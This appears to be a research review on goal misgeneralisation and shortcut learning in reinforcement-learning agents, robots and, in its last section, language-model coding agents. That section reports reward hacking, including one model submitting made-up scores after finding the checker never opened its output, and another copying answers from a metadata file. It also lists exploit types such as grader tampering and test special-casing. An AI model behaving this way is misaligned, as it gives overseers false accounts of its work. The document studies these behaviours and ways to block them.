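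If this is right, most of the first 100 agents had learned to read the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect this happened because the textures behind the maze were unevenly spread across the channels, which would make the line easier to pick out in some channels than in others. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

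Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested the explanation on individual agents. An agent that reads the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Across the agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variance in the preference for the yellow gem (R² = 0.56), which was less than they expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

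Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only the red channel shows this line, so the agents should not have had to choose between channels. The agents were then offered a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the training line, yet roughly half of the agents pursued the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know why.

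All of these agents received RGB images, so the experiments did not vary the colour format. The results suggest that the format gave agents two ways to find a yellow line, and that the seed and the backgrounds affected which one an agent learned. A person looking at the maze would probably not have thought of "whatever is bright in the green channel" as a possible goal.

If we identify goals by what an agent competently steers towards, this agent's goal is to reach things that are bright in the green channel. One could object that this is a blind spot and not a goal, because an agent that ignores the red channel never detects the red line and so does not reject it. However, the red line was in the agent's observation, and training produced a network that did not use it.

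### Agents that followed shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. Their agents also learned to reach coloured shapes in a maze from RGB images. The possible goals were crosses, diamonds, plusses and rings, in red, blue or black. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each red or black object. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. The other 190 of the 298 agents trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, in some or all stages.

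Brown and Young tested what the agents preferred by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which object they reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair.

They then asked whether each agent's choices were coherent. If so, it should be possible to score every object so that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of these remaining pairs. This is surprising because the agents without distractors had never had to choose between two objects in training.

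On average, shape affected these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But colour sometimes mattered more. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, while one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. So whether an agent seems to follow colour or shape can depend on which shape it trained on, even with the same network and colour format.

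Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, even though it got no reward for them in the second stage.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is

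v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, such as "red" and "cross". The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others.

The simulated agent reaches its goal with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that most increases

J = p + τ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

The term in brackets is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or miss it. This term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without a distractor, J stops rising when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from the numbers at the end of the first.

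Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a starting value to the behaviour of all the agents together. The fitted τ was 0.698, so training on a goal raises its value to about 1.43. A simplified version of the model shows why early goals persist. Suppose every feature starts at zero and training on one feature does not affect the others. The features of a goal then gain value in proportion to their strengths, which in the fitted model were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds:

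| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

After training on the red diamond, the simulated agent already gives a red cross a value of 0.81, because it is red. That value needs to rise by only 0.62 to reach 1.43, so the cross shape gains less than half the value it would have gained without the earlier training. Nothing in the second stage reduces the value of diamonds. Likewise, the real agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than those trained only on a red cross.

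In 87.71% of clear cases, the full model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The figure fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the agents trained in two stages with about half the error of a model that treats every outcome as equally likely.

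### Why colour in one maze and shape in the other?

Brown and Young attribute the stronger effect of shape to their agents' convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. They cite two earlier papers on classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, matched objects by shape instead of colour 68% of the time. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), researchers trained one network to name objects by shape, which produced a shape bias, and another to name them by colour. They describe the colour task as much simpler because a single pixel of the right colour is enough.

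Both networks had therefore learned from labels that favoured shape, so neither result shows that a convolutional network favours shape without such training. Langosco and colleagues' agents, which also used convolutional networks, appeared to favour colour.

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence that training matters. Its agents moved around a simulated room and earned a reward for bumping into the object that matched a word. For example, the made-up word "dax" always referred to a black pencil. The researchers then gave the agents the word "dax" and a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour, while those that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape.

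Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent may have favoured colour over shape under balanced training because the RGB input gives colour directly, whereas the agent has to work out shape. They did not test this with another colour format. If this explanation is right, Brown and Young's result is more puzzling, because their agents also received RGB images and trained on goals that had both a colour and a shape.

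The two maze studies differ in several other ways that might explain the conflict. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, so an agent trained on yellow can easily miss an object of either colour. Brown and Young say their red, blue and green use one channel each, which might make this error less likely. But their black goals would have been invisible on a black floor, so the floor must have been lighter. A red object might then also stand out as a dark patch in the green or blue channel.

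Shapes were also easier to see in Brown and Young's maze, where each square was 16 × 16 pixels. Squares in the largest of the original mazes were only two or three pixels across. Poor visibility cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first simplified maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line even though they could see both shapes. The studies also used different convolutional networks and different shapes.

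Nobody appears to have tested which of these differences matters. One could train two groups of agents with the same network, mazes and seeds but different colour formats, for example by giving yellow its own channel in one group, and then show both groups the same pairs of objects, using the format each group was trained on. If the preferences differed consistently across many seeds, the colour format would be responsible.

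*What's color got to do with it?* (2023) offers the closest comparison of formats. It trained face recognition networks on images stored as hue, saturation and brightness instead of RGB. The change did not consistently affect accuracy, except that a shallower network did worse. This suggests that deeper networks can adapt to either format, but two equally accurate networks could still rely on different features.

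### Equal information, unequal difficulty

Relabelling observations leaves optimal behaviour unchanged but can make it much harder to learn. In *Beyond Information Sufficiency*, Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger (2026) trained a six-joint robot arm to reach targets. Some agents received observations based on the arm's joints, and others received positions in space. Both observations had nine numbers and in theory contained equivalent information. When the agents controlled the velocity of the arm's hand through space, those that received positions had a success rate over 60 percentage points higher. The agents that received positions also worked on the physical robot without further training.

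A simpler arm shows why this might happen. If an arm has two joints, at angles a and b, and two sections of length one, its hand is at

x = cos a + cos(a + b), y = sin a + sin(a + b)

An agent that observes the hand's position can subtract it from the target's position to find which way to move, but one that observes only the angles first has to learn something equivalent to these formulas.

*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect. Joint positions and the target's position were enough for the task in theory, but agents needed 150 to 200 million steps to reach 80% of targets. When the hand's position was added to the observations, agents learned faster and reached 96%. Making the network deeper did not solve the problem.

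Not every change of encoding matters this much. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared 110 agents that learned to inspect a spacecraft. The choice of reference frame made little difference, but giving the agents a count of the points they had already inspected made them worse.

These experiments mostly test whether an agent can learn a task, not which goal it learns. Bhat and colleagues' agents all had the same targets and reward, and failing to reach a target does not show that an agent learned a different goal. Testing which goal an agent learned would require a task in which two goals fit the training. For example, researchers could always place the target where the arm must adopt the same posture to reach it, then lengthen the hand after training. An agent that had learned to adopt the posture would miss the target,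 while one that had learned to bring its hand to the target would adjust. Observing joint angles might make an agent more likely to learn the posture goal, but the experiments did not test this.

Difficulty could still affect goals indirectly. If two goals earn the same reward, training may instil whichever is easier to learn, and the encoding helps determine which one that is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested a version of this idea in classifiers. They gave each example two hidden features, s and c, and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

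x = α_s w_s s + α_c w_c c

w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set how large each feature is in the input. Increasing α_s makes s more prominent without making it more informative about the right answer.

When both features predicted the answer 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. If s was large enough, they relied on it too much even when it was less reliable than c. In images of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features, networks also relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less reliable.

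This is the clearest evidence that an encoding can decide which of two equally good features a network uses, because Hermann and colleagues changed the encoding while keeping the information the same. But a classifier labels its input and does not pursue a goal, so the result makes it plausible, but does not show, that an encoding could affect a learned goal in the same way.

### Simplicity, architecture, order and chance

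A general bias towards simple solutions might explain these results without any special role for the encoding. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained classifiers on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the answer perfectly (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021). They then tested the networks on images in which these features disagreed. All three kinds of network relied most on colour, consistently across ten random seeds. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied most on size.

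They explain this by the length of each feature's shortest description. Simple features correspond to more of a network's possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to find one of those settings. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features, as well as proxies that agents achieve more often than the intended goal. In one of their mazes, agents earned a reward only for opening chests but learned to collect keys even when they had more than they could use.

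How simple a feature is depends on the encoding, so simplicity isn't really a competing explanation. Red has a short description in RGB because it has its own channel, while yellow requires two. If a format stored object outlines in their own channel, shape might become the simpler feature.

Simplicity also depends on the network. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on larger networks for reinforcement learning, measures a design's bias towards simplicity by how simple its outputs are with random parameters, before training, and designs can differ on this measure. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on prominent features, while linear models were relatively unbiased. The data also matter. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) found that networks relied most on shape in ordinary photographs, more evenly on colour in medical images, and strongly on texture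 in remote sensing, and concluded that a network's design does not fix such biases.

The coin game gives further evidence that the encoding alone cannot determine which goal is learned, because two parts of the same agent learned different proxies from the same images. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

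In Brown and Young's experiments, what an agent trained on mattered more than the order of training. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could considerably change what the agent valued, but a version of their model that left out the order predicted preferences almost as well as the full model. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse.

Chance also affects which goal an agent learns, and its effects are occasionally large. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and changed only the seed. Exactly one agent remained highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young used only one seed for each sequence of goals. Their model predicted so many agents' preferences that chance can't be the main cause overall, but it might explain any single agent's behaviour.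 If an experiment on colour formats trained only one agent in each format, a difference between two seeds could likewise look like an effect of the encoding.

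## Does taking misleading inputs away give an agent the intended goal?

If an agent has learned to follow the wrong feature of its observations, an obvious remedy is to delete that feature and retrain the agent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* with Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. A game ends when one player has 21 points, so the score difference ranges from −21 to 21.

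The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues sampled 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights. To return a shot, an agent has to bring its own paddle level with the ball, and it can do this by following the opponent's paddle, which is nearly always at the same height as the ball. Agents that follow the ball and agents that follow the opponent both win, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

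Researchers had trained agents on Pong for years without noticing this. They often used importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but did not show how the agent used each one.

### A bottleneck that people can read

Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose decisions pass through a *concept bottleneck*, a stage that lets through only quantities people can understand. First, an extractor turns the last few frames into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed, hand-written functions then compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance from one to another. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these quantities. Finally, an algorithm copies the network's behaviour into a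 decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests.

The tree for Pong based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To check this, the researchers tested trained agents in two altered games. In NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, it returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits the ball back. In NoEnemy, both the concept-based agents and ordinary agents that learned from pixels fell to random play, which scores about −20.7 in the normal game.

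Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report scores in LazyEnemy for six algorithms that learn from pixels:

| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Performance collapsed for five of the six agents. IMPALA's performance hardly changed, although it was one of the weaker players to begin with, so the same game and reward do not always produce the shortcut.

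Because of the bottleneck, Delfosse and colleagues could simply remove the opponent from the list of objects, a step they call pruning, and train new agents. These scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for concept-based agents that received the full list and 16.4 for agents that learned from pixels. The pruned agents could also play NoEnemy. A motionless opponent could not mislead them directly, because they never received its position.

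NoEnemy is not quite a fair comparison, because pruned agents are used to not seeing the opponent, but its absence from the observations is unfamiliar to the others. LazyEnemy is a better test because every object is still on the screen and only the relation between the paddle and the ball has changed.

In a separate experiment, the researchers left the opponent in the observations and added a reward for keeping the agent's paddle close to the ball. These agents did not rely on the opponent either. Two goals had fitted the training equally well, and a designer could favor the intended one by changing either the observations or the reward.

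When the reward favours the wrong behaviour, pruning inputs is much less useful. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Even an agent that sees the joey therefore has an incentive to stay and fight. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, after which their agents completed the level. Extra rewards can also lead to unintended behaviour. In a skiing game, the researchers first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

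### Easier games, worse scores

To test whether Pong was an exception, Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games, made by overwriting values in the games' memory. They tested agents on 17 games and 32 altered versions. Most of the changes were meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder, so that added difficulty would not explain a lower score.

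They checked this with 128 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. On the altered versions, scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one, and fell considerably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

The agents did far worse. Blüml and colleagues measure a drop as a share of the agent's advantage over random play. For example, if random play scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, PPO's advantage falls from 38.7 to 5.7, a drop of 85%, while IMPALA's falls from 29.7 to 26.7, a drop of 10%. Even IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based algorithm overall, lost more than half its advantage in 10 of the 15 games, and the others generally lost more.

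Some of the failures are large. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With all the cars stopped, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. In Boxing, changing the colour of the player's character lowered PPO's score from 99 to −1.

Agents that received objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour. The concept-based agents with decision trees had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But when the researchers changed how a game worked, all the object-based agents still suffered large drops in most cases. The Pong case would lead us to expect this. A list of objects can leave out colour, but the opponent's paddle is also an object, so the list still includes its position, which is as good a guide to the ball's position as it was on the screen. The list helps mainly because a person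 can read it and remove misleading items.

The comparison with people is a little unfair, because the people already knew what cars and balls are, while the agents had only ever played one game. But that doesn't make the agents' training scores good evidence of what they had learned.

### The driver that watches its own brake light

The same problem was found earlier in imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two models that learn to drive from video. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same video with the dashboard covered. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, and drives worse than the second despite having more information.

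Training favours the light because the driver's braking rarely changes from one frame to the next. Suppose the recorded driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it matches the driver in 198 frames out of 200, or 99%. A rule based on pedestrians that matches the driver in 97% of frames would score lower. On the road, however, a model that follows the light never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the model has braked.

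*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that the light and the braking go together in the recordings because a hazard on the road causes both. The hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. Once the model is driving, its own choices control the light, so the light no longer shows whether there is a hazard.

de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the agent's previous action to its observations in several simulated tasks. In Pong, for instance, they printed a symbol for the last move on the screen. Agents with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as agents without it, or never did. In Pong they were better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings kept back for testing, but scored lower when they played. A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which the paper reproduces, found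 the same reversal. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than one that did not, but drove 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had about twice as many collisions.

So testing on more recordings would not expose the problem. Someone has to intervene, by changing what the agent relies on and seeing what happens. The proposed method starts with an observation made up of n features and a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros that says which features to keep. During training, the masks are random, and the network receives the masked features together with the mask:

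π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the observation and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask. This single network contains a policy for every possible mask. The researchers can run these policies and compare their total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. In the driving example, policies whose masks hide the light would soon stand out.

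With 30 features there are over a billion masks, too many to try each one, so the method uses the trials so far to estimate a weight for each feature. On two simple control tasks, running a few tens of episodes recovered most of the lost performance and identified the right features. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

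The method also needs features that it can switch off separately. When the researchers scrambled the three numbers that described one task, so that each new number mixed all the old ones, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Finding out which input is misleading also takes some information about what the designers want. The trial runs, for example, are scored by reward, which the original recordings did not contain.

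Researchers disagree about what to call these failures, and some attribute them to an imitator's own mistakes leading it into new situations rather than to confusion about causes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews both views and concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either name. Each instance has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

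### Robots that do better with less

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found a misleading input in the robot's sense of its own body. Robots that learn from demonstrations usually receive camera images along with readings of their joint angles or the position of their hand. In one task, a robot learned to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. The researchers then changed the height of the table and counted successes in 30 attempts:

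| What the robot received | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position readings, ordinary wrist camera | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The same, with readings shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, with random noise in the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| No position readings, ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No position readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

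Because the table was always at 80 cm in training, the robot could learn where its hand should go without using the images to find the pen. Once the readings were removed, it had to use the images. Across three tasks of this kind, the average success rate at new heights rose from 0% to 85%. Across a wider set of tasks, the average success rate when the target was moved sideways rose from 6% to 64%.

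Removing the readings worked only because the robot's commands specified hand movements relative to the hand's current position. If the commands had specified changes in joint angles, the same command would have moved the hand differently at different table heights, and the robot could not have corrected for this without receiving its joint angles.

In the last two rows of the table, the robot had no position readings. At 90 cm, it failed 13 out of 30 times with the ordinary camera, which sometimes didn't have the target in view, and only once with the wide-angle cameras. Taking away a misleading input helps if what remains is enough for the task. Otherwise the robot has to rely on whatever it can see, which in training may be another proxy.

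An observation bottleneck can remove a proxy, but it can also create one by hiding what matters. Pong may contain an accidental example. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that their agents preferred the opponent's paddle because it is always visible, while the ball flickers on the screen. They did not test this by removing the flicker. If a designer had pruned the ball from the list of objects and kept the opponent, the agents would have had little choice but to follow the paddle, and would still have won in training.

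Even the successful pruning may have removed useful information, since a player who can see the opponent can aim away from it. The pruned agents managed without seeing the opponent by hitting steep shots that this particular opponent had trouble returning, but those shots might not work against another. Similarly, colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones. The designer has to know the task well enough to choose what to remove, and the bottleneck does not supply that knowledge.

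### Inputs that designers cannot simply remove

Sometimes the same input contains both the misleading feature and the features the agent needs. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They told three such models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a can of coke instead. They also fine-tuned a model called π₀ on data that paired one instruction with camera viewpoint A and another with viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with images from viewpoint A, it carried out the first instruction.

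Nobody can delete the viewpoint from a photograph and keep the spoon. Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which many laboratories collected separately, each with its own scenes, cameras and tasks. They measure how far the relevant features, such as the instruction, and the irrelevant ones, such as the viewpoint, predict each other. If two collections of equal size have no features in common, this measure is

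4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of both kinds of feature within each collection, in bits. With one viewpoint and one instruction per collection, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the instruction completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four instructions in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which four instructions are possible, however. Only overlap between the collections, such as the same instruction filmed from both sets of viewpoints, removes that clue. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend more varied and overlapping data, and they found that artificially altering existing recordings also reduced the shortcuts.

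Guo and colleagues describe an input that was easy to remove but that most designers would have kept. They add a small correction module to a large robot model that they leave unchanged. When the robot goes wrong, a person takes over, and the module learns the difference between the person's action and the model's. It seems natural to show the module the action it is supposed to correct. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, this made things worse:

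| System | Success rate | Overlap with target |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a module that sees the model's action | 40% | 50.9% |
| With a module that does not | 95% | 80.4% |

Suppose the model would move the hand 3 mm and the person moves it 5 mm, so the right correction is 2 mm. A module that receives the model's 3 mm as input can produce the correction by working out the person's whole movement and subtracting 3 mm. The system then adds the 3 mm back, and the model's contribution cancels out. Guo and colleagues prove that, if the module can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the person's action from scratch. The proof does not show that learning from scratch must fail, but they argue that it fails here because the module is small and has only a few corrections to learn from. Their remedy did not remove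 all information about the model's movement, since the module still received its size.

### Are these failures of goals?

A sceptic could accept all these results but deny that they concern goals. An agent that observes poorly or has bad habits may have the intended goal but fail to achieve it. Goal misgeneralisation requires an agent to pursue the wrong outcome competently, and several of these cases do not meet that standard.

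The car that waits for its brake light hits a pedestrian because it has copied a pattern that stopped working, and it isn't pursuing any particular goal when it does so. In many of the failed attempts with Guo and colleagues' correction module, the gripper hovered over the right spot and made small adjustments until time ran out, which looks like a lack of skill. The Freeway failures are similar. Three of the six algorithms scored well above zero, between 34 and 40, in a version labelled as stopping the cars at the edge, so those agents were still trying to cross the road. They seem to have failed because of cars standing still in other places.

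Pong is harder to classify. Delfosse and colleagues call it goal misalignment, but an agent that plays at random level when the opponent disappears is not competently pursuing any goal. LazyEnemy could be more revealing. If the agent lines up its paddle with the motionless opponent while the ball goes past, its behaviour fits the goal of matching the opponent's height, but the scores alone do not show whether it does this. Even then, one could argue that the agent is trying to hit the ball and has a wrong belief about where it is, much as a driver with an old map still wants to get home. The same doubt arose about the maze agents that followed one colour channel. But in Pong the ball is visible, and the agent doesn't use it to correct the supposed belief.

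The pen robot's failure can also be described in two ways. The robot may have been aiming for a remembered place instead of the pen, or aiming for the pen but looking in the wrong place. It still had all the necessary skill, since it succeeded every time when the researchers shifted its position readings to match the new table. To distinguish the two descriptions, an experimenter could put a second object at the remembered height, leave the pen in view, and see which one the robot went for.

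Kangaroo seems more like a case about goals. HackAtari's NoDanger version removes the monkeys and falling coconuts, which makes the route to the joey safe, yet PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 and DQN's from 9,669 to 19. These drops are consistent with the agents having learned the goal of fighting monkeys rather than reaching the joey. But the agents may never have learned the route, and the original game rewarded fighting, so they could have learned that goal without any misleading observation.

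The robot that picks up the coke comes closest to competently pursuing the wrong outcome, because it completes a recognisable task. The sceptic can reply that the robot misunderstood the request, since the instruction never had much influence on it. But for a robot that is supposed to get its goals from instructions, ignoring the instruction is hard to distinguish from having the wrong goal.

The sceptic's distinction matters less when the reward itself reflects the confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study in which programs learned reward functions from people's preferences between pairs of robot runs. In three tasks, the learned functions rewarded features that merely accompanied what people wanted, even when the programs had many comparisons to learn from. A robot trained on such a reward would pursue the wrong goal even if it saw clearly and moved skilfully.

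## Does tool access change which shortcuts language-model agents take?

Most of the agents described so far learned their behaviour through the interface under study. Language-model agents allow a different kind of experiment, because developers can add or remove a model's tools after training.

A language model only receives and produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to a program called a harness, which runs the model in a loop. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes this loop. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a file editor. If the model's reply includes a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when a reply includes no tool request. The tools and their permissions make up most of the agent's action space, and the tools'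 results are among its observations.

The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) do not change during such a run. If researchers run one model with two sets of tools, any goal it learned in training is therefore the same both times, and a difference in its behaviour is not evidence that the tools changed that goal. The model also receives no reward during the run, so the incentive claim here can only be about which behaviour would do best on the task's checks.

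### Thirteen models and six kinds of exploit

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether agents running on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek take shortcuts when they could do the work honestly. Each agent had a command line, a Python interpreter and access to files, but no network, and had 15 minutes for each task. The tasks covered four kinds of work: cleaning data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each kind had six steps, which Thaman set either separately or in chains where later steps needed earlier results. The general instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring.

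One program recomputed the right answers, and a set of rules searched the record of each run for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman distinguishes six kinds of exploit:

| Exploit | What the agent does | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes answers from files that are not part of the task | Permission to read those files |
| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that measure its work | Permission to change them |
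| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps or invents their results | A checker that does not verify earlier steps |
| Proxy gaming | Meets a shallow test of format without doing the work | A weak test |
| Special-casing | Handles only the examples in the visible tests | Sight of the tests |
| Denial of evaluation | Stalls or crashes the grading | A way to disrupt the grader |

Sequence manipulation was the most common type of exploit, at 31%. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted made-up scores with an empty model file.

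Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were doubtful, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

### Taking access away

The standard version of the benchmark copied common practice, with grading scripts and information about the task stored where the agent could read them. Thaman then made four changes, first one at a time and then together:

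| Change | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each change had removed the same fraction of exploits with or without the others, about 1.3% would have remained, so the four changes seem to have blocked largely different shortcuts. The 6.5% figure is higher than the simple average of the 13 models' main exploit rates (about 4.6%), so it is best compared only with the other figures in this table.

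The success rate was 83.2% before the four changes and 82.8% after them. Exploits were rare enough that losing them could have lowered success by at most about six points, but it fell by only 0.4 points. This suggests that most agents that lost a shortcut either did the work honestly or would have failed anyway.

Reduced file access is the clearest change of interface. It left the agent with only the files it needed, a folder for its answers and some scratch space. Protected grading also changed the interface, by moving the grader out of the agent's reach and making its files read-only. But it changed the scoring too, by making the grader stricter about the format of answers, so we can't attribute its whole effect to access.

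One of Thaman's examples comes close to an interface swap. OpenAI's model o3 had to find the identifiers of certain requests in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 used two calls to list the task folder, find a metadata file that already contained the identifiers, and copy them into its answer. When Thaman removed the metadata folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

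o3 therefore had the ability all along, and the folder changed only which route took the least effort, as the unlocked bin did in the kitchen. This supports the incentive claim but is little evidence about o3's goal. An agent whose goal was to give its user the right identifiers would have had as much reason to read a ready-made index as one whose goal was to satisfy a grader.

### Work the agent cannot check

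In the chained tasks, exploits were uncommon at one or two steps and somewhat more common at three or four. The rate jumped at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to what the agent can observe. In every kind of work, the agent can check its own results during the first four steps, for example by counting records. The fifth step is the first that the grader scores against something the agent cannot see, such as held-out data. Honest work is then less certain to pass, which makes a shortcut more attractive.

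The levelling off after five steps counts against the idea that exploits accumulate as chains get longer. But the fifth step may be harder in other ways, and each model attempted only five chains of each length. A direct test would be to let some agents check their fifth step against a sample of the grader's data and keep everything else the same.

Exploits also became more common when the tasks got harder but the tools stayed the same. The harder versions of Thaman's tasks had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. A successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the smallest increases could be due to chance. Thaman describes the available exploits as unchanged, but the harder versions contained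 more decoy files, so the agents could not observe quite the same things in both versions.

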